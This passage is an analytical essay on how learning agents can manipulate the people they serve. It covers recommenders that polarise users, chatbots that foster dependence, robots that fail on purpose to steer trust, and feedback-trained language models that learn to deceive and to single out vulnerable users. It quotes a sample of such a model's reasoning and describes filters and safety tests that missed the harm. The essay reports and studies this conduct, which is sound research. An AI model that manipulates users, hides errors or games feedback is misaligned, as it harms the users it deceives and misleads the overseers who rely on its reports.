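Under the path rule, the recommender may have a control incentive over the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical change to the record would easily remove the link between interests and clicks. The weekly log has the same problem, since it can look identical for a dependent user and a non-dependent one.

### When tampering is possible and when it happens

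Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the agent has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden user variable at some point. This requires that the agent can change the variable and that the change increases its expected reward. The agent may still not tamper, for instance because it never discovers the opportunity or because something else yields more reward.

The second definition concerns what the agent has actually learned. Let π be its policy, and let π′ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced if actions had no effect on the user's later preferences. The agent "exploits" user tampering if

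π(s) ≠ π′(s) for at least one state s

The test with two training runs is based on the second definition. If the agent plans with a belief about the user, the designer would compare the two policies' actions given the same belief.

One differing choice is enough to meet the definition, but two runs of the same learning process can differ by chance or because two actions are equally good. A designer should therefore repeat both runs several times and check how much reward the difference is worth. To do so, the designer can run both policies with users whom the agent can affect and compare the total rewards.

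The second run also has to use simulated users, since nobody can stop a real person from being affected by what they read. The test's reliability therefore depends on the accuracy of the designer's model of how users change. If that model wrongly assumes that verdicts don't affect dependence, the two runs will be identical and the agent will pass, whatever it does to real people.

### Thirty recommendations to five kinds of user

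Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender that could tamper. In each episode, it made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The hidden variable consisted of the user's probabilities of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
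| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers built a polarising effect into these users. Whenever the recommender showed a left-wing user an article from the right-wing source, the simulation multiplied that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged above 1, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists did not change. The idea came from studies in which seeing opposing views on social media often made people more partisan, but the simulation greatly simplifies this effect.

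The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the tabular version, which keeps a separate estimate for every situation. Commercial systems mostly use neural networks, but the tabular version provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have converged to a good policy without tampering even if tampering earned more reward.

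With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses indicated their political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. For the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists articles they already liked. It went through the same stages with users whose preferences had not occurred in training.

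A rough calculation shows why the right-wing articles come early. Suppose each one multiplies a strong-left user's interest in left-wing articles by 1.1 (an invented figure). Replacing one left-wing article with a right-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender gains clicks overall only if it still has at least eight left-wing articles to show.

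Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train the comparison policy that their second definition requires. They inferred tampering from the pattern of recommendations, and the inference is convincing in this case. If recommendations could not change the user, a recommender that had already identified a user as left-wing would gain nothing by showing them right-wing articles for a quarter of the episode.

It is less clear how much the agent gains from tampering. A simple baseline earned similar reward by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy, even though a less harmful one would have earned about as much. But the baseline polarised people too. For a partisan user, about three of its ten random recommendations would have come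 from the opposing side, so we cannot tell from its reward how much a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find a polarising effect and use it without being told to. The researchers wrote that effect into the simulation themselves, so the result is not evidence that recommenders polarise real people. Researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in language models.

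### Why fixing the reward function does not help

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering differs from an agent interfering with its own reward, although the two look similar because the user's response decides how much reward the agent gets. This difference determines which remedies can work.

In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns outcomes into reward. In one of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' examples, an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area, and two squares act as switches that set whether each kind of object earns or loses points. The designers want only diamonds, but the agent scores highest by setting both switches to positive and collecting everything.

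A recommender that polarises its users makes them more likely to click but does not change the reward rule, since each click still earns one point. In an MDP, the likelihood of a click is part of the environment's transition probabilities, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering". Likewise, a chatbot that makes people dependent changes how often they return, but not the reward for each return.

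Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe several ways to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function. Three of them do not carry over to users:

- The agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, while allowing for the fact that it may act on a different one later.
- The agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and learns about it from what the user says and does.
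- The agent uses the reward function that it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy.

All three rely on an assumption called uninformativity, which in Kasirzadeh and Evans's version means that the hidden variable must not affect what the agent sees next. The position of a switch could meet this condition, but a user's interests cannot, because they affect the user's clicks, which the recommender records. The recommender needs this record to learn which recommendations work.

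For the weekly chatbot, uninformativity would mean that dependent and independent users are equally likely to write any given message, so the agent could not estimate dependence from messages. Any agent that can infer a user's state from behaviour therefore violates this assumption. Another remedy, rewarding the agent according to a fixed model of the user's preferences, does not need the assumption but has its own difficulties.

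### What one week of reassurance is worth

Applying the test to dependence requires new invented numbers. Suppose the operator rewards the weekly chatbot for how much people use it. A week of coaching earns a reward of 1.0, because the user works through a decision at some length, and a week of reassurance earns 0.8. But each week of reassurance has a 0.10 probability of making the user dependent, and a dependent user yields 2.0 in every later week, whatever the chatbot does, because they come back about every small decision. The example assumes that coaching never makes anyone dependent and that dependence does not fade.

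One week of reassurance instead of coaching reduces the chatbot's reward by 0.2 that week, but adds an average of 0.10 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.1 in each later week. The chatbot breaks even after two later weeks and gains from then on. Over H weeks, coaching throughout earns H, while reassuring once and then coaching earns 0.8 + 1.1 (H − 1), which is larger when H is above 3.

| Weeks counted | Coach throughout | Reassure once, then coach |
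|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| 26 | 26.0 | 28.3 |

The reward counts only use, not dependence. But once the horizon exceeds three weeks, an agent that plans well will reassure people because this may make them dependent. In the second run of the test, where reassurance cannot make anyone dependent, coaching earns more every week, so the agent always coaches, whatever the horizon.

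The example also shows that a control incentive can exist without the best policy tampering. With a two-week horizon, the chatbot earns 2.0 by coaching. If it could coach this week and still have the user become dependent as often as after reassurance, it would earn 1.0 + 1.1 = 2.1. Changing dependence alone would change the reward, so there is a control incentive and tampering is learnable. But the chatbot can only cause dependence by reassuring the user, which lowers this week's reward by more than it raises next week's, so the best policy is to coach.

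When the chatbot plans over ten weeks, its best policy is to reassure users for the first seven and coach them for the last three, when a newly dependent user would not have time to make up for the reward lost by reassuring. This policy earns a reward of 12.3 instead of 10.0 and leaves 52% of users dependent. Like the recommender, the chatbot accepts less reward early on to change users in ways that bring it more reward later.

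These results depend on the 10% figure, which a designer would have to estimate or guess. If reassurance made only 5% of users dependent each week, the agent would gain from it over horizons longer than five weeks. At 1%, the agent would gain over horizons longer than 21 weeks, which is still less than half a year. A designer unsure of the effect should run the test with a range of values, including some that seem too small to matter.

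How long dependence lasts is just as important. If half of dependent users recovered each week, the later gains from one week of reassurance would never exceed the initial loss of 0.2. If 5% recovered each week, the gains would still exceed that loss over horizons of four weeks or more. The incentive to reassure is therefore strongest when dependence lasts longest, which is also when it is most harmful.

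Penalizing the agent for user dependence weakens its incentive to encourage dependence but may not remove it. If the operator subtracts 0.5 for each dependent week, that week still gives the agent 0.5 more reward than an independent one, and the agent gains from reassurance beyond five weeks instead of three. A penalty of 1.0 removes the gain if the estimator detects every dependent week. If it misses half of them, the average penalty drops to 0.5.

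### How far ahead the agent looks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result of the same kind. Suppose an agent can permanently change how a user judges its actions, and its reward depends on the user's judgement at the time. If the agent can earn more per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then making the change is the best policy once the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers only changes that happen with certainty, but the reasoning behind the dependence example is the same.

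Shortening the horizon removes some incentives for harmful influence but not all. With a horizon of one week, the chatbot in the example has no incentive to cause dependence. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the recommender less afterwards, so a recommender with a longer horizon will avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might avoid clickbait but learn to make people addicted because that increases its reward.

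Influencing the user can also increase the agent's total reward only at intermediate horizons. In an example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step if it leaves the user alone. If it influences the user, it loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then gets 9 in the third, and the reward falls by 1 each step after that. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who ran the test at 4 steps and at 20 would find nothing wrong, so the test needs to use the horizon that the agent will have in practice.

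A discount factor of 0.9 per week still leaves the agent with an incentive to make the user dependent. With that factor and no fixed end date, the agent gains 0.9 in later reward from one week of reassurance and loses 0.2. The incentive disappears only if the discount factor is two thirds or lower. Between two thirds and 0.9, the agent would cause dependence for the sake of reward over the next few weeks and give almost no weight to the consequences a year later.

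### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

An agent's horizon can differ from the one its designer chose. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance, revealed if the learning process would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the agent behaves that way. Short-horizon training can hide an incentive that is present, because the learning signal leaves out the later benefit.

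Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which training methods keep a program from acting on such incentives. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, which considers only the current error, the program did not learn to exploit this.

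The researchers then added population-based training, in which several copies of a program learn side by side. At intervals, the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies every copy's settings. Programs trained this way often made the worse prediction when it would make their later task easier. Each program still learned only from its current error, but the selection step favoured programs whose earlier predictions had had this effect. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

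A chatbot operator could reproduce this by accident. Suppose the operator trains each version on ratings of single replies, then keeps whichever version has the most returning users after a month. The training doesn't use users' later behavior, but the operator still selects for versions that make people come back, possibly by making them dependent. Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition refers to the whole learning process, so both runs of the test should include this selection between versions.

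Training on ratings of single replies may also do little to prevent replies that could weaken a person's control over their own judgements or actions, if the ratings reflect how satisfied people feel at the time. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which developers use to train assistants by scoring replies according to what people tend to prefer. They generated several replies to the same message and picked the one the model scored highest. Sometimes that reply could weaken the person's control even though better alternatives were available, but the model showed no strong preference for such replies.

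### Harm without an incentive, and influence without harm

An agent can pass the test and still make people dependent. Suppose reassurance earns 1.0 and coaching 0.8, the reverse of the earlier figures. The chatbot then reassures every week in both runs, because reassurance earns more even if it has no effect on the user. The policies are identical, so the chatbot is not exploiting user tampering, but 65% of its users are dependent after ten weeks. Their dependence is a side effect, which the chatbot would avoid only if its objective included a penalty for harm or a limit on it.

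Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition for this reason. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user develop differently than if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects as well as deliberate influence, but it does not measure the size of the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a graded version, which measures the distance between a user's expected preferences under the agent's policy and under a baseline policy. It then limits both the total shift and the shift in any one step. The result depends heavily on the baseline, since comparing the agent with an inactive chatbot can give a different answer from comparing it with one that coaches the user.

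The test can also count helpful influence as tampering. Chen and colleagues' robot dropped a bottle on purpose so that a partner who trusted it too much would guard the wine glass. It would have had no reason to do this if its actions could not affect trust. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, the robot was exploiting its partner, even though the partner's trust became better calibrated and the glass was safer.

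The same is true of a chatbot that coaches to avoid a penalty. In the ten-week budget example, a high enough penalty on dependence made coaching the better policy. If the chatbot could not affect dependence, it would reassure everyone, because reassurance brought more reward each week. This difference shows that the penalty gives the chatbot an incentive to change its users, in this case by making them more independent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the operator trusts the estimate of dependence used to set the penalty.

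## What agents with a model of the user have done with it

Chen and colleagues' robot dropped bottles on purpose only in simulation. When they tested it with people, it never failed, and it used its estimate of the participants' trust to build that trust before taking a risk.

### Starting with the bottles

In the table-clearing task, moving the can of fish earned 2 points and dropping it lost 4. The wine glass was riskier, with 3 points to gain or 9 to lose, and the bottles carried no risk. The researchers compared a robot that planned with a belief about the person's trust with one that assumed this trust never changed. They tested both on 201 people who watched videos online and on 20 who worked with a real robot arm. Participants filled in trust questionnaires, but the robot did not receive their answers.

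The robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, but people who had only just met the robot often took the glass themselves. The trust-based robot cleared the three bottles first and left the glass for last. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the other robot. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass, although only ten people worked with each robot. Teams with the trust-based robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

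The questionnaires showed no significant difference in average trust between the two groups. The robot seems to have benefited mainly from waiting until it had succeeded several times before reaching for the glass. It never failed, so any trust it gained was justified, but a robot that was bad at handling glasses could gain trust in the same way by moving bottles first.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that breaks the glass nine times out of ten. An attempt at the glass was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team did better if the person stepped in. At first the robot went for the glass straight away, when people trusted it least. The researchers then allowed it to fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

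With these changes, the robot reached for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low and the robot had no reason to fail deliberately. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that their trust was high, dropped the bottles and only then reached for the glass.

The robot failed deliberately in a setting where the researchers had reduced the reward for bottles, so it lost little by dropping them. Dropping all three gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original reward, the robot would give up 3 points and need a drop of about 38 percentage points.

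Chen and colleagues compared this reward-maximising policy with one that maximised trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the reward-maximising policy scored −1.36 on average and the trust-maximising policy −1.65. The difference is statistically clear but small for a task in which breaking a glass loses 9 points. It also depends on simulated people who behave as the fitted model predicts, and the researchers did not test deliberate failure on real people.

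They describe the result as calibration, and there is a good case for that because the person becomes less willing to let the robot handle a glass it would almost certainly break. The person and the robot also share one score, so both gain.

The robot can carry bottles, but it has led the person to think otherwise. Their trust is now more accurate about the glass and less accurate about the bottles. A model that represents trust as a single number cannot represent this error. The next time the two clear a table, the person may carry every bottle unnecessarily. The person made the right decision about the glass because the robot misled them, so the behaviour also looks like manipulation.

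If an agent can talk, failing on purpose to lower a user's trust seems better described as manipulation. Chen and colleagues used failure partly because their robot arm could not speak, and they point out that human teammates would tell each other what to expect. A chatbot can tell a user that it is often wrong about family quarrels. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced overreliance in a similar way, by having their assistant give reasons against its own advice. Deliberately bad advice about a lease might lower trust just as well, but a user who followed it could end up with a bad lease.

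### When a reliable robot gains from distrust

Chen and colleagues' robot deliberately lowered people's trust in it because it was unreliable at handling glasses. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot with accurate information also lowered trust, because people who distrusted it were easy to steer.

A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The team loses points for both injury and delay. It loses 110 points if the person meets a threat without the gear and 61 if they meet one wearing it. At a safe site, it loses 50 points if the person wears the gear and 6 if they don't. The robot is rewarded only for keeping the team's total loss low.

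When the simulated person does not follow the advice, they either decide alone (disuse) or do the opposite (reverse psychology). With reverse psychology, someone whose trust is 0.2 does the opposite 80% of the time. The robot can steer this person as reliably as someone whose trust is 0.8, by recommending the opposite of the intended action. The advice usually turns out to be wrong, so trust falls further and the person becomes easier to steer. When trust is near 0.5, the robot tends to give bad advice, because a failure counts twice as much as a success in this simulation, so low trust is quicker to reach.

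Under disuse, a distrustful person decides alone. The robot considers its own scans more accurate than the person's information, so it gains nothing from giving bad advice. When Guo and colleagues had the robot consider the person better informed instead, it preferred to be trusted less.

To correct the manipulation, they added a bonus to the reward:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) · 1(A_k), with λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

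R_m is the original reward at site k, and 1(A_k) equals 1 if the robot's advice matched what was at the site and 0 otherwise. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 0.1 at the last.

The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot assumes that a distrustful person | Reward | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if the person decides alone | Final trust |
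|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Task and bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Decides alone | Task only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus stopped the robot from driving trust down but left trust about where it began. A robot that assumed disuse, and so had no reason to mislead anyone, raised trust to 0.48. The bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points if the person did the opposite of what they were told. If the person decided alone, the manipulative robot had the wrong model of them, and the bonus raised the score by 46 points. When trust started high, at 0.67, the bonus barely changed the score. With the bonus, the robot still gave reversed advice to distrustful people at the last site, where being trusted had almost no remaining benefit.

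Guo and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for actions that raise trust, but in the simulation they give it when the advice is right. The two are equivalent only because the simulated person sees the outcome at every site. Users of a weekly advice chatbot seldom find out whether its advice was right, so a bonus for gaining their trust would reward persuasive advice. Rewarding correct advice instead would require the operator to know the right answer.

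### Taking advantage of good faith

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses "trust" in a different sense, in which a trusting person assumes that the robot is not choosing its actions to influence them.

In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds, and each can bring up to two plates per round. Both are rewarded for plates on the table, but each does better if the other carries them. Carrying takes the robot little effort, and if the person knew this, the robot would bring all four plates. But the person has to infer the robot's effort from its behaviour. If it brings only one plate in the first round, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two in the second. The robot's reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's falls from 4 to 2.

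A person who suspects the robot's motives avoids being fooled only if they already have good reason to think that carrying is easy for it. The robot then has to bring all four plates. Without that prior knowledge, even a suspicious person ends up carrying two.

The influence can also benefit the person. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal, where the person at first greatly underestimated the weight the robot gave to avoiding effort. The robot started by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over, and both did better than when the robot simply pushed. If the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the robot could do worse than if it had simply pushed.

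They also ran a small study in which ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a pole on a cart, together with a virtual robot. In some trials the robot always helped, and in others it began by tipping the pole over. The researchers wrote the robot's behaviour by hand, based on what their model recommends. With the tipping robot, participants were in control more of the time, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They were also less likely to agree that the robot wanted the pole upright (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the helpful robot), although that was its goal. Yet they felt they understood both robots about equally well, so a user's own sense of understanding an agent may be a poor safeguard.

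Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could help in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on assistance. A chatbot that coaches its users serves a similar purpose, but it can openly ask them to try before it helps.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation. They then used the model to alter explanations to steer people towards a chosen decision. This worked in experiments on several tasks, whether the intention was good or bad, and participants often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

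### Chatbots that learn whom to encourage

In all these cases, the researchers gave the agent a model of the person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) gave their chatbots only ratings from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to tell vulnerable users from the rest without being given such a model.

Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users for one or two turns. Some users wanted to talk about a problem such as drinking or gambling, and others to book a ticket, get advice on a risky decision or discuss politics. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more replies like those in the top sixteenth of conversations and fewer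 like those in the bottom sixteenth, and repeated the process.

When harmful replies could win over every simulated user, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. If the booking system failed, for example, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through, since they could not see the error.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations vulnerable, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a short note about each user. The researchers had asked for notes implying that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

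The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable group and gave the rest appropriate advice. The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical versions of a restaurant owner, Mateo, who asks for help because he keeps shouting at his staff and wife. The chatbot helped him look for the causes of his anger when the note described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when the note described him as considering the chatbot infallible.

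The average ratings, out of 10, show why the chatbot learned to discriminate:

| Chatbot | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained only with vulnerable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The chatbot trained only with vulnerable users gained 4.3 points with them and lost 5.4 with everyone else. On these figures, encouraging a harmful habit raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot can't tell which, encouraging the habit would almost never raise the expected rating. A note that reveals whether a user is vulnerable moves the probability close to 0 or 1, so the size of the vulnerable group hardly matters. An operator would also struggle to notice this behaviour, because the higher ratings from vulnerable users raise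 the overall average by only about 0.04 points.

The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users when its notes didn't mention dependence or gullibility. In follow-up runs where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in whether they said the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. In runs without notes, when the two groups' first messages differed only subtly or not at all, the chatbot could tell the groups apart by the user's second message. It then acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with other users.

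Real users are less predictable than these. Srinivasan and Thomason mention earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI, so a note about someone's personality might reveal little about how they would respond. But the result with colours suggests that a chatbot trained on ratings could use any detail that does predict those ratings.

In the therapy conversations, the chatbot worked out which kind of user it had and adapted its reply, without changing anyone's hidden state. The risky-decision conversations come closer to user tampering. Users were unsure about a choice such as skipping a dose of medication. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more users go ahead.

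The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. For one user, a man considering methamphetamine to stay awake at work, it wrote "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not show a plan to exploit his dependence, because the instructions repeatedly pressed the chatbot to explain its motives, and its training reward was based on the rating of a single reply, not on return visits. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. More often, the chatbot justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

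### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, had little effect in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which would have made a harmful chatbot look safer. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harm, since the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original model.

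The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot said it would be and suggested trying a trailer first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed. The filter missed many such replies, even though the error was in its input and its instructions were to treat hiding an error as deception.

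These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

### A chatbot that knows how the user feels

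*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, August 2026) analyses an emotional-support chatbot that has more information about the user's state than the user does. The paper is theoretical and has no data.

The user needs support with probability p. The chatbot knows whether they do, and tells them they are in either a bad state or a good one. The user keeps talking only if they then think they are at least x likely to need support, while the chatbot gains whenever they keep talking. If p is below x, a user who hears nothing will leave. The best strategy for the chatbot is always to tell users in a bad state the truth, and to tell users in a good state that they are in a bad one with probability

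τ = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − x) / x]

τ is the highest rate at which the chatbot can lie before users stop believing it. With invented values of p = 0.2 and x = 0.5, τ is 0.25. The chatbot then tells 40% of users that they are in a bad state, and all of them keep talking, although half are fine. With an honest chatbot, only the 20% who need support would keep talking.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies do not make users worse off, but this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that says nothing. In the model, users gain 1 − x if they need support and stay, and x if they are fine and leave. With these values, the average gain is 0.4 with either the lying chatbot or no messages, and 0.5 with an honest chatbot, so the lies remove all the benefit users would have gained from the chatbot's knowledge.

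The paper also argues that self-knowledge protects users. If users' own sense of how they feel is right with probability α, the chatbot can convince those who feel fine only by lying less often. At α = 0.75, the lying rate τ falls from 0.25 to about 0.08. The printed formula then gives 13% as the share of users who keep talking, which must be an algebra slip because it is lower than the honest chatbot's 20%. The correct figure is about 27%.

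But the chatbot can do better by giving up on users who feel fine and concentrating on those who feel bad. It can tell 75% of users in a good state that they are in a bad one, and 30% of all users will keep talking. In this example, self-knowledge protects people who judge their own state correctly, but those who feel bad when their state is good hear more lies than before. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to do something similar, except that this chatbot sends everyone the same messages and users sort themselves by how they feel.

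### What happened with real users

No published experiment has repeated the vulnerable-user training with real people, which Williams and colleagues considered too costly and possibly unethical. But companies have trained chatbots on real users' reactions, and two cases show some of the effects.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They first trained a model to predict from up to ten turns of conversation whether a reply would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for replies with high predictions. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety stayed in place. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million user messages for each:

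| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase is about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The significance test treats every message as independent, although one user may send many, so the smaller increase is uncertain.

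The chatbot became more cheerful, and reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In some chats, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in every turn. Repeatedly ending conversations is unlikely to foster dependence, so training on approval need not lead to more use. But Han and colleagues did not measure trust or dependence, so they cannot show whether either changed. They suggest retention and trust as future training signals. Using either would directly reward the chatbot for changing users' hidden states.

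The other case was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the resulting concerns. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a newly added reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's account of its own mistake does not isolate the effect of the ratings as an experiment would, but the behaviour resembles what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation.

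In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like the longer horizons YouTube tried, this change should discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could reward dependence if dependent users report being satisfied.

### When nobody can read the agent's model of the user

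A designer who gives an agent an explicit trust variable can inspect how the agent uses it. Guo and colleagues plotted the robot's recommendation at every level of trust and could see the threshold below which it reversed its advice. They could also swap in a different model of the person to find out which assumption caused the manipulation. A robot that tracks only trust also cannot single out people by other traits, such as a liking for red.

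A chatbot trained on ratings has no such variable to plot, so designers can discover what it has learned about users only from its behaviour. They can change one detail about a user, as in the two versions of Mateo, keep everything else the same and compare the replies. But what the chatbot has learned may depend on any detail in a note or message, so someone has to think of the right one to test, and few people would have thought of a favourite colour.

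The two-run test for user tampering would miss the therapy chatbot. Those conversations lasted one turn and the simulated users never changed, so the chatbot would learn the same policy in both runs and pass. A designer could catch it by training a second chatbot without access to the notes. If that version gave vulnerable users sound advice, the notes made the targeting possible. Removing them from the deployed chatbot might then help, but only partly, because some of the chatbots learned to recognise vulnerable users from their messages alone.

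## Checking whether the agent gains by distorting its estimate

A chatbot penalized for its users' estimated dependence may gain by making them only look less dependent. Whether it gains depends on how the operator estimates dependence from users' answers and calculates the penalty from that estimate.

Suppose 30% of the weekly chatbot's users are dependent, and the chatbot can ask, "Would you have struggled to decide this without me?" Dependent users say "yes" with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, and I assume that asking does not change anyone's state.

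### A charge equal to the belief

The chatbot can expect a "yes" from 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of users. A "yes" raises the probability of dependence from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, and a "no" lowers it to 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10. If the charge equals the belief, the average charge after asking is

0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30

This is the same penalty the chatbot would receive without asking, so, as with the weekly penalty for dependence, it has no reason to avoid this question or any other. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that Bayes's rule fixes the average of the possible later beliefs but does not otherwise restrict them.

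The chatbot gains from asking if it can act on the answer. Suppose coaching a user lowers the chatbot's reward by 0.2 and halves the probability that the user is still dependent when the operator works out the charge. Coaching everyone would reduce the average charge by only 0.15 per user, so a chatbot that doesn't ask won't coach and loses an average of 0.30 per user. After a "yes", coaching reduces the expected charge by 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 lost by coaching. Asking everyone and coaching only those who say "yes" lowers the average total loss to 0.26.

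This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) restates the theorem as the claim that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. One condition is that the agent's choices don't alter the probabilities of the states it is learning about. A question that made users more or less dependent would break that condition.

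### A charge that starts at a threshold

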